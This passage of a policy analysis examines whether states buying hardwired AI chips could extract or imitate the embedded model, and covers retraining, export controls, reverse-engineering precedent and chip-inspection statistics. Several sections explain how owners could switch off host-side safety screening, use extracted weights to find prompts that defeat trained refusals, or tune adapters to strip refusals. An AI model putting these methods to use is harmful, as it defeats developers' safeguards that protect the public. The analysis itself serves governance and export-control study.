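The new model learns more from each answer if the chip outputs its score for every possible next token. After "The sky is", for example, the score might be highest for "blue", lower for "clear" and very low for "seven". Li's design sends all 32,000 scores to the host. If a chip outputs only a randomly chosen token, the customer can run the same text many times and count how often each token appears.

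Huang and colleagues proposed scrambling with a key as a defence against imitation and tested it on an eight-layer image network. Scrambling might stop a thief, but the supplier would have to let a paying customer use the key. Limiting the chip's speed or total number of answers would slow imitation but make the chip less useful.

### When a state would still choose delayering

A state that already has the design files has little reason to delayer a chip, but getting those files means penetrating a company that may notice. The state can delayer chips it already owns in its own laboratory, and the supplier may never find out unless it counts or inspects the chips.

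Imitation can start the day the chips arrive, and it doesn't require a way to expose a thin layer over a large area. But it takes a lot of computing power for training, which the hardwired chips can't provide. A state may want hardwired chips because it can't buy enough GPUs, and it could then find it easier to get microscopes than to train a large model, especially if the estimate of $62 million to $125 million to scan a model with a trillion weights is roughly right.

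A state with enough GPUs would probably try imitation first and might also start delayering. The text it collected for imitation could later help repair a copy with misread weights. Delayering would be most worthwhile if the chip's model were far better than anything the state could train, because an imitation would then probably miss more of the original's abilities. If the state's own models were nearly as good, imitation might close most of the gap before the laboratory finished reading the first chip.

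## What would a state gain from the weights beyond having the chips?

A state that owns hardwired chips can already use the model in private, as much as it likes, without the supplier's permission. With the weights, it could also retrain the whole model, run as many copies as its own computing power allows, and give the model to anyone.

### Remote access, chips and weights

The table compares a state that uses a closed model over the internet, one that owns hardwired chips, and one that has the weights.

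| | Remote access | Hardwired chips | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model offline | No | Yes | Yes, on its own GPUs |
| Make more copies | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tune the model | Only if the supplier offers it | Only through adapters | Yes, every weight |
| Remove refusals | Only with clever prompts | With prompts, and perhaps adapters | Yes, by retraining |
| Study the internals | No | Only what the chip reveals | Yes |
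| Build a successor | By imitation, within query limits | By imitation, without query limits | Yes, directly from the weights |
| Lose the model if the supplier objects | Yes | Only if the chip has an off-switch | No |

A state that relies on remote access to a model can lose it overnight. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government lifted the order on 30 June and that Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day. A foreign ministry that relied on Fable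 5 would have been without it for almost three weeks.

A ministry could use hardwired chips without the developer being able to log its use or revoke its access. *AI baked into silicon*, an essay on the Falk AI blog, compares such chips to open models for this reason. The manufacturer also can't correct a flaw in the fixed weights after delivery.

A supplier could change this by building in an off-switch. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) discusses chips that run only with cryptographic approval, possibly from several parties. An off-switch would remove much of the independence the customer is paying for. It also wouldn't prevent extraction, because the weights stay in the metal after the chip stops working.

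The chip's owner may also be able to avoid some of the developer's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they can also screen prompts and answers with separate software. According to National Law Review, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. If a supplier put a model like this on a chip and ran the screening software on the host computer, the owner could switch that software off, leaving only the refusals trained into the weights.

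With the weights, a state could also record every intermediate result and calculate which prompts are most likely to defeat those refusals. The same prompts should work on the chips, and perhaps on the supplier's own service if it runs the same model. A government whose hospitals and ministries use a foreign model may also want the weights to check whether the supplier trained the model to mislead these institutions, which is very hard to do from the answers alone.

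### What adapters already allow

Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* says that the HC1 uses low-rank adapters, a common type of adapter. If a layer multiplies 4,096 inputs by a fixed table of 16.8 million weights, an adapter of rank 8 adds two thin tables. The first turns the 4,096 inputs into eight numbers, and the second turns those into 4,096 corrections, which the chip adds to the layer's normal outputs. Together, the two tables have 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as the fixed table.

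An HC1 owner can train an adapter on a GPU using the published Llama weights, then load it onto the chip. This is harder if the model's weights are secret. Training normally works backwards from an error in the answer, through every layer, to calculate how to change each adjustable weight. That calculation also uses the fixed weights, and a chip designed only for inference probably can't do it. The chip's owner would have to ask the supplier for an adapter or find one by trial and error, changing the adapter's numbers and keeping the changes that improve the answers.

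Trial and error works much better for some tasks than for others. *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space* (Wu, Lin and Yao, 2026) compared several ways of tuning a four-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B. Three of them used trial and error, running the model only forwards, as a chip does. On school maths problems, the untuned model got 25.9% right and the best of these three methods got 27.6%, while the paper's own method, which also works backwards through the model, got 41.6%. But on a test of turning spoken-style requests into structured commands, the best forward-only method raised the score from 0% to 46%, compared with 67% for a version of the paper's own method. All these methods changed the model's own weights instead of an adapter, so the results are only a rough guide to how well adapter tuning would work.

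Removing refusals may be more like the second task, since the model already has the ability and only needs to respond differently. A customer might therefore be able to do it without the weights, especially if the chip is fast enough to test a huge number of changes. *AI baked into silicon* predicts that tampering with the adapter memory would be harder than fine-tuning an open model but possible for a well-resourced group, and that a successful method would spread. A supplier could make the chip accept only adapters with its digital signature, but this would make the chip somewhat less useful to honest customers.

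### Can a state retrain a quantised copy?

The rounded weights in an extracted copy wouldn't prevent a state from retraining it. *QLoRA*, a 2023 method by Dettmers and colleagues, keeps four-bit weights fixed and trains a 16-bit adapter on top. *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026) cites QLoRA as evidence that four-bit models can be fine-tuned without losing performance.

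Wu and colleagues' results for the larger Llama 3.2 3B are mostly consistent with this. The table gives the model's scores on the same maths problems.

| Version of the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 16-bit, before fine-tuning | 56.9% |
| 4-bit, before fine-tuning | 49.1% |
| 16-bit, after fine-tuning | 67.1% |
| 4-bit with a 16-bit adapter, after fine-tuning | 65.1% |
| Entirely 4-bit, tuned with Wu and colleagues' method | 67.1% |

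Quantisation lowered the model's score by almost eight percentage points, but fine-tuning closed most or all of the gap. With 7,000 training examples, the 1B model scored 41.6% in four bits and 38.9% in 16 bits. With 167,000 examples, it scored 54.5% in four bits and 55.9% in 16 bits. All of the tested models are small, and the HC1 stores some of its weights in only three bits, so a copy of a large hardwired model could behave differently.

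A state could also convert each of the copied four-bit weights to a 16-bit number and train all of them. The copy would start with the original rounding errors, but training could change the weights to any value. Converting the result back to four bits can undo the gains from training. When Wu and colleagues merged the 3B model's adapter into its weights and rounded them again, the score fell back to 49.1%. That loss would matter mainly if the state wanted to build the retrained model into its own hardwired chips.

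The developer may not have a much better version of the weights than the one on the chip. OpenAI, for example, did the later stages of gpt-oss's training with most of the weights quantised to 4.25 bits each, and released the models in that form. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could fine-tune released models to bypass refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither revoke access nor add protections. The same would be true of extracted weights. Fine-tuning a small model takes only modest equipment. *When Less is More* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, the HC1's model, on a single GPU, using four-bit weights and an adapter.

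A state can also build a different model from quantised weights. In *Quantization-Aware Healing*, Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) cut OpenAI's released gpt-oss 120B to about half its size. They trained the smaller model to match the original's scores for possible next tokens, quantised it to four bits, and trained it against the original again. The final model scored 67.4% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 69.0% for the original, and about the same as the original on a coding test. It scored 7.3 points lower on reasoning about very long documents.

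The original model served as the teacher throughout. A hardwired chip could also be the teacher if it outputs its scores, but cutting the model down to make the student requires the weights. Ryskulov and colleagues used eight servers of Nvidia H200 GPUs, and the final training stage took 400 steps. Many governments could afford this, and it would give them a model that no longer looks much like the one the supplier delivered.

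### What the weights don't include

Extraction doesn't reveal the training data or the developer's methods, which matter most to a state that wants to train its own next model from scratch. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss 120B took 2.1 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about three months on 1,000 of them. A state that extracted such a model would avoid that one training run, but would need as many GPUs as anyone else to train a new model.

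The chip also doesn't contain the optimiser state, the temporary numbers (typically two for each weight) that training software uses to track recent adjustments. These help a developer resume an interrupted training run. People who fine-tune open models normally start without them, so their absence wouldn't be much of an obstacle.

Computing power is a bigger problem. At 4.25 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about 530 gigabytes. Disk space for that is cheap, but running the model takes at least seven GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the memory needed for conversations. One copy can serve many users at once, but a state that bought hardwired chips because it couldn't get GPUs would have few GPUs to run more copies on. At first, it might get more use from its chips than from the weights.

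A state with its own chip factories could also use the extracted weights to make hardwired chips with the same model, so it would no longer depend on the supplier's deliveries. It would have to design the circuits first, but reverse engineering the supplier's chips would have taught it a lot about how to do that. *AI baked into silicon* notes that Taalas uses manufacturing techniques that are a few generations old, so China could conceivably make similar chips.

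Further training may also become possible on cheaper hardware. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) reports training gpt-oss-20B, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, with four-bit calculations. The four-bit training took 5% more steps than 16-bit training to reach the same target.

### The argument for delivering chips

Very little has been published about exporting hardwired models. The only explicit argument in favour appears to be a postscript to *AI baked into silicon*, which suggests that a country could buy a million chips with a model adapted to its language and culture. It could then run important services without depending on a foreign supplier, and the supplier wouldn't give away too much power, because the chips can't run other models. The chips would become outdated quickly but could still help with healthcare and routine public administration.

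The postscript doesn't discuss whether the buyer could extract the weights. The buyer can't replace the hardwired model, and the postscript gives models built for military purposes as an example of what the chips couldn't run. But a good general-purpose model can also translate intercepted messages or write software for an army.

Governance researchers have discussed related ideas, but none seems to have published an analysis of exporting hardwired models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers chips that are good at inference but bad at training, as a way to show that a country isn't training large models. The main risk it identifies is that people could repurpose such chips for training. A hardwired chip should be safer in this respect, because it can't load a different model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes subsidising chips with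 built-in controls for national health systems, farm advice and education, which are similar to the uses in the postscript. Debates about export controls usually focus on either chips or weights, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* observes, but a hardwired chip contains both.

The case for delivering the chips is still serious. If the weights stay in the metal, the supplier decides how many copies exist. A million chips would make 20,000 copies of a trillion-weight model, at 50 chips per copy. The customer can lend or sell chips to an ally, but then has fewer itself. If the customer misuses them, the supplier can refuse to send more or to replace those that break. Newer models also make the old ones less valuable every month.

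The supplier's control over who gets the chips would be imperfect. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites estimates that more than a million of Nvidia's deliberately slowed-down chips have reached China through grey markets since the US introduced export controls in 2022. It also reports allegations that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. But smuggling doesn't increase the number of chips made, so the limit on the total would still hold.

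Even a limited supply of chips could do a lot of harm, though. *AI baked into silicon* describes a scenario in which someone buys a few thousand cheap devices with built-in models and uses them as a data centre for disinformation. This wouldn't require extracting the weights, so the supplier should count it as a risk of delivering the chips.

### The argument against

All of these limits hold only if every extraction attempt fails. If one laboratory succeeds once, the state can copy the weights onto a disk and give them to its army, its intelligence agencies, its companies or its allies. None of them would need the supplier's chips or a laboratory that can extract weights. One employee could also leak the weights to the public. The supplier could stop delivering chips, but it couldn't get the weights back.

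The supplier might not find out about the extraction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on someone being able to check how a customer uses the chips and whether they end up elsewhere, but provide no way to do so. The customer could also destroy 150 of its many thousands of hardwired chips and report them as faulty. It could then retrain the copied model, change its name and style, and use it only on secret networks. A supplier that never learned of the extraction would keep delivering new models.

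The argument against delivering the chips is therefore stronger if the customer is a capable state, which could probably extract the weights from most designs. The remaining argument for delivery is mainly that the model won't be worth much by the time the state succeeds.

### Would the model be out of date?

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on its index of general ability, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A state can download an open model for free, so extracting a closed one gives it a lead only until open models catch up.

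Suppose a supplier finishes a model, releases it online, and orders chips on the same day. Even if the chips are ready in the two months that Taalas claims and arrive at once, the state gets a lead from extraction only if

2 months + extraction time < the lag of open models.

With a lag of four months, the state has two months to extract the weights. Scanning a trillion-weight model with 20 microscopes would take seven months by the earlier estimate, so the state would finish five months after open models had caught up. With 100 microscopes, scanning would take about six weeks, leaving the state ahead for two or three weeks. These figures exclude shipping, sample preparation and decoding, any of which could use up the remaining time, and a first attempt could easily take years.

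The ageing argument therefore works well for the model's commercial value, at least with the current lag. But ageing also makes the chips less attractive. They would be ahead of open models for only about two months after manufacture, so a customer would have to want them mainly for their speed, low power use or low cost. In that case the supplier could put an existing open model on the chips, leaving nothing secret to extract. Exporting a closed model makes sense mainly if it stays better than open ones for longer, which would also make extraction worth more.

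The four-month figure is also an average over many abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. With that lag, the state with 100 microscopes would be ahead for three and a half months instead of a few weeks. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think recent open models can do many of the coding and other practical tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. The lag could increase sharply if the developers of the best open models stopped publishing their weights.

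Extracted weights also stay useful longer than the chips, because a state can train them on recent events, teach them to use new tools, or combine them with its own research. The chip's owner can make only the changes that fit into an adapter. How quickly models lose their value without updates is less clear. *AI baked into silicon* says that new frontier models appear about every six months, while The Next Platform argued in February that major releases were becoming less frequent and that users were growing attached to the models they had.

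### Dangers that outlast a commercial lead

A model loses its commercial lead when a better one appears, but it can still do everything it could before. Suppose a model can break into half of a country's water companies. Even if a newer model can break into 90% of them, the old one can still break into the same half until those companies fix their systems.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that older models become less dangerous because the people with the most computing power get each new ability first and can use it to develop countermeasures. It may therefore be enough to control the newest models instead of guarding old ones forever. This is plausible for software, where defenders can use a better model to find and help fix the flaws an older model could find. The argument is weaker for industrial equipment that no one updates,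 and for biological weapons, because vaccines take time to test, make and distribute even if a model helps design them.

Extracted weights could remain unusually dangerous for years in areas where developers deliberately leave abilities out of the open models they release. OpenAI, for example, filtered hazardous biological knowledge from gpt-oss's training data. Even if an open model matches a closed one on Epoch's index a few months later, it could still be much less useful for making a weapon.

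A supplier can test for this before it orders the chips. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did so before releasing gpt-oss. The company fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, giving it web browsing for the biology tasks and a coding environment for the hacking challenges. The fine-tuned model was still worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and in biology it was only slightly better than existing open models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

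The same test would suit a model intended for hardwired export. If its most dangerous retrained version were no worse than what anyone could already download, extraction would add little danger, and a supplier could deliver the chips without relying on them to keep the weights secret. If the retrained version were much more dangerous, the danger would outlast the two months of manufacturing and the few more months of scanning.

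## How do states treat exports whose secrets can be reverse engineered?

US export law has separate rules for a machine and for the information needed to make it, and a hardwired AI chip is arguably both. At the end of 2026 the US had no standing control on model weights, although its controls on chips had become stricter. Governments that export weapons have dealt with a similar problem for decades and generally assume that someone will eventually take the equipment apart.

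### Is the chip a product or information?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs most American export controls on products with both civilian and military uses. It distinguishes between commodities (physical things), software and technology. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an article by lawyers at Mayer Brown, explains that technology means information necessary to develop, produce or use something. A jet engine is a commodity and the drawings for it are technology, so a company may be allowed to export the engine but not the drawings.

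Inspecting a machine can also reveal how to make it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* counts inspecting an item as a "release" of technology if the inspection reveals that technology to a foreign person. Anyone who causes a release needs the same authorisation they would need to export the technology directly.

Delayering a chip and photographing its vias is clearly an inspection, so reading the weights this way would be a release if they are controlled technology. But the reading happens in a foreign laboratory after the sale, and the rule covers inspections that reveal technology, not the sales that make them possible. BIS could argue that a supplier causes the release by knowingly selling a chip with readable weights to a state that has the laboratory to read them. The supplier could reply that buyers can learn something from almost any machine, so by that logic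 no one could export an engine without a licence for its drawings. There seems to be no public ruling on this for a chip that contains a model.

The chip itself is easier to classify. BIS rates advanced chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Under the October 2023 thresholds, a data-centre chip falls into the most tightly controlled class, 3A090.a, if its TPP is 4,800 or more. A TPP of 1,600 is enough if the chip also has a TPP of at least 5.92 per square millimetre.

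At its claimed speed of 17,000 tokens a second, the HC1 uses 8 billion weights per token. With one multiplication and one addition per weight, that is about 270 trillion operations a second. If the inputs have eight bits, the TPP is about 2,200, or 2.7 per square millimetre, so the HC1 would fall below both thresholds. This estimate is rough, and the official score could be higher because it is based on a chip's theoretical maximum speed.

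Certain advanced logic chips are also presumed to belong in 3A090.a. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a new rule leaves factories fewer ways to overcome this presumption when they make chips for designers without approved or authorised status. This should be less of a problem for AMD, an American company, than for a designer in a country that the US trusts less.

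The TPP score doesn't depend on which model a chip contains, so two chips with the same base design would score the same even if one held a harmless model and the other held a model that could help make weapons.

### The control on closed weights

For almost two years, US regulations also controlled the weights themselves. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and created category 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so BIS had classified weights as information.

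Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes the control, which applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS thought no existing model met the criteria. The control exempted published weights, as well as closed models trained with less computing than the largest open model, so the threshold would rise as open models grew. Exporters needed a licence for every country, and BIS would normally refuse one unless the destination was on a short list of close allies.

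The HC1's Llama weights would have been exempt from the US control on model weights because Meta had published them. A chip with a leading closed model could have been covered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) extended the control to weights trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US rules, including fine-tuned or quantised versions, so rounding a model to four bits for a hardwired chip would probably not have avoided it.

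If an interface at an approved data centre could output data fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the same rule required the operator to restrict it to a narrow, well-defined set of functions. By the earlier estimate, a state with 100 microscopes could scan a trillion-weight model in about six weeks. BIS wrote the provision for network connections, not microscopes, but it shows that BIS was worried about extractions taking up to six months.

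The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule. Thompson Hine, a law firm, reported that BIS officials had been told not to enforce it. However, the text stayed in the regulations, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule and that the administration should have submitted it to Congress.

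In June 2026, the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through an unpublished letter to the company rather than under 4E091. In the letter, the government cited its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. It treated access over the internet as a release, although users never receive the weights. The Mayer Brown lawyers call this unprecedented and point to three earlier opinions in which BIS took the opposite view of remote access to software. An Anthropic customer sued, partly on the grounds that the government had exceeded its authority.

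If sending questions to a model over the internet counts as exporting it, shipping a chip that answers them offline would be hard to exempt. A court could still reject the government's reasoning.

BIS finally removed 4E091 in November 2026 through its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the related control on foreign-trained weights was also removed. The new rule, in force since 19 November, focuses on hardware. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

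One aim of the rule is to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on rented American chips. A hardwired chip can't train a new model, so it poses little of that risk. But the rule also covers computing power used to run advanced models, which a hardwired chip provides.

BIS used to say that renting out computing power wasn't an export, because the customer received no commodity, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as a significant departure from this position and questions whether BIS has the authority for all of it. The rule also lets BIS tell individual companies that they need a licence for specified items. BIS would therefore probably find a way to require a licence for a hardwired chip with a leading closed model, but it would decide case by case, without a published standard for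 how hard the weights must be to read.

### Is it legal to take the chip apart?

American law generally allows people to study a chip they have bought. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 gives the owner of a chip's layout exclusive rights to reproduce it for ten years. But section 906 lets others reproduce the layout solely to teach, analyse or evaluate the ideas and circuits in it. They can then use what they learn in an original layout. Congress wanted to stop companies from selling direct copies of each other's chips without ending the industry practice of studying competitors' products.

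Photographing a hardwired chip's layers to understand how it works seems to fit this exception. Making new chips with the same via pattern could infringe the owner's rights. Running the extracted weights on a GPU probably wouldn't, because this law protects chip layouts and a file of numbers isn't a layout.

Trade-secret law doesn't help the supplier much either. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 doesn't count reverse engineering as an "improper means" of getting a secret. A supplier might claim copyright in the weights, but whether copyright covers them is unsettled.

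The supplier could instead make the customer sign a contract that forbids delayering. This might work well with a hospital or a bank, which could be sued and would have little use for a microscope laboratory. It would work badly with a state, which can claim immunity in foreign courts, keep the evidence secret on national security grounds, and change its own laws. The supplier could ask the state for a large deposit and keep it if the state breaks the contract, but only if the supplier finds out about the extraction.

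### Planning to lose the equipment

Promises about how an export will be used can be worth little. In 1946 and 1947, the British government let Rolls-Royce sell the Soviet Union several dozen jet engines, including its powerful Nene, reportedly on the understanding that they were not for military use. Soviet engineers copied the Nene and produced it as the RD-45, which powered the MiG-15 fighters that fought American and British Commonwealth forces in the Korean War. Rolls-Royce later sought licence fees but never received them.

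Soviet engineers had to work out which alloys could survive in a hot turbine, and Soviet factories then had to make every engine. Extracting a model's weights from a chip is harder than working out how an engine is made, but copying the weights afterwards is much easier than building more engines. A supplier of hardwired chips should therefore be even warier of relying on a promise than Britain should have been.

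Modern arms exporters try to protect the equipment itself. The US Department of Defense's 2015 anti-tamper directive requires weapons programmes to identify their critical technology and protect it against reverse engineering. The methods include coatings and sensors like those on secure chips. According to the Pentagon's guidance for weapons buyers, the aim is to make reverse engineering so slow and expensive that the US will have a newer generation by the time an adversary succeeds.

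This is close to the argument that a hardwired model will be out of date before anyone can extract it. The rule works best for secrets that lose their value when something replaces them. A radar's secret frequencies are useless to an enemy once the radar uses different ones, but an extracted model keeps its abilities after a newer model replaces it.

Another method is to leave out the parts whose secrets the supplier can't risk losing. The US Army's newer Abrams tanks have depleted-uranium armour, for example, but the tanks that the US sells abroad generally don't. Russia displayed a captured Ukrainian Abrams in Moscow in 2024, but the US had sent Ukraine a version without that armour, so there was less to learn from it.

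For hardwired chips, this would mean choosing a model whose weights the supplier could accept the customer having. It might be an older model, a smaller one, or one trained without hazardous biological knowledge. A retraining test like OpenAI's for gpt-oss would help the supplier decide.

The supplier could still decide to restrict exports too late to protect the weights. Nvidia's H20 was an AI chip with reduced performance, designed to comply with US controls on exports to China. In April 2025, the US government decided that exporting it to China required a licence after all, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. According to National Law Review, sales resumed in July. The government could stop further H20 shipments at any time, but stopping shipments of a hardwired chip wouldn't protect its weights if the customer had already extracted them.

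### How powerful an attacker is a state with the chips?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, divides attackers into five levels. The lowest is amateurs with up to about $1,000. The fourth covers ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies and similar groups, with around 100 people, a year and up to $10 million. The fifth covers a top agency's highest-priority operations, with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

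By the earlier estimates, learning to read a hardwired chip would cost about $8 million in salaries, and scanning one HC1-sized model would add $1.2 million to $2.5 million. The total is about the budget of a fourth-level operation, although the work is assumed to take two years and RAND assumes one. Scanning a trillion-weight model would cost $62 million to $125 million at commercial rates. That would require a fifth-level operation but use only about an eighth of its maximum budget. A capable state that badly wanted the weights would operate at the fifth level.

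RAND's levels mainly concern attackers who must reach weights that the developer is guarding. They might hack its network, bribe an employee or break into a building, and they risk being noticed at each stage. A state that owns hardwired chips already has physical access to the weights, so it can work on the chips for as long as it likes and make mistakes without alerting the developer.

The RAND team recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. Delivering 10,000 chips from which someone could read the weights does the opposite. The team also thought that defending against the fifth level wasn't yet possible in 2024 and would need help from national security agencies. They were judging developers' own data centres, where the defender controls the building, the staff and the network.

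### Keeping track of the chips

A supplier could try to regain some of that control through conditions on the sale. The most restrictive condition would be to keep all the chips at a site in the customer's country, guarded around the clock by the supplier's staff or by inspectors both sides trust. The customer could still use the model without an outside connection, but no chip would leave without the guards' knowledge.

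The cancelled AI Diffusion Rule offers a template. It would have required approved data centres to have round-the-clock guards or intrusion sensors with a 15-minute response time, to vet their staff, and to have procedures against the seizure of chips. Operators would have had to report theft, loss or tampering during delivery within 30 days, and to account for their chips every six months, including any lost, damaged, moved or resold.

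Reporting every six months is too infrequent for hardwired chips. By the earlier estimate, 20 microscopes could scan an HC1-sized chip in about four days, so a laboratory that had already practised the method could have the images long before the next report was due.

The number of missing chips could also be very small. If the whole model fits on one chip, one good sample contains all the weights. Three samples would let an analyst settle conflicting readings by majority vote, and two more could be used for practice. Those five chips would be 0.05% of a customer's stock of 10,000.

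Random inspections would probably not reveal that five chips are missing. Suppose inspectors choose 100 of the 10,000 serial numbers and ask to see those chips. Each missing chip has a 1% chance of being chosen, so the inspectors have about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of choosing at least one of the five. To have a 95% chance, they would have to check about 4,500 chips.

Repeating the inspection raises the chance of detection only slowly. Twelve monthly inspections, each checking a new random sample of 100 chips, would have about a 45% chance of detecting that at least one of the five chips is missing. The state could have finished extracting the model within that year.

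An inspection is more likely to detect missing chips if a trillion-weight model is spread over 50 different chips. If 150 of the 10,000 chips were missing, enough for three samples of each pattern, an inspection of 100 would have a 78% chance of finding at least one missing. With one sample of each pattern, the state would need only 50 chips, and the chance would fall to about 40%.

A full count is much more reliable and takes fairly little work. At one minute per chip, checking all 10,000 takes 167 hours, which 20 inspectors could do in one long working day. If the count is accurate, it will reveal even one missing chip. The inspectors would have to count every site at the same time, or the customer could move counted chips to the next site before they arrived.

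Inspectors would also have to check more than serial numbers, because a customer could remove the chip from a card and leave the card in its rack. Running the model on each card would expose a missing chip, unless the card secretly passed the questions to another chip. The supplier could instead give each chip its own secret key and have it sign a random number for the inspectors. This would be harder to fake, although a capable state might extract the keys from the few chips it had taken.

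Broken chips need their own rule, because a state could report a chip as faulty and send it to the laboratory. If, for example, 2% of chips failed each year, a customer with 10,000 would have 200 failures to report, enough to hide the loss of 150. The supplier could require the customer to return every failed chip before receiving a replacement. Delayering destroys a chip, so if the supplier opens the returned package and finds the original silicon intact, no one has delayered that chip.

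The supplier couldn't be so sure about a chip that came back burnt or in pieces. It could weigh the fragments to check whether they add up to a whole chip, or refuse to replace chips it can't identify. The return rule would also have to cover chips the customer no longer wants, because an obsolete chip still contains its weights.

These conditions make secret extraction harder, but the customer can also act openly. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002, after removing their seals and cameras from its reactor site. A government that wanted a model badly enough could send soldiers to the chip site and take as many chips as it needed. The supplier would know immediately and could stop further deliveries, but it could not get the chips back before a laboratory had read them.
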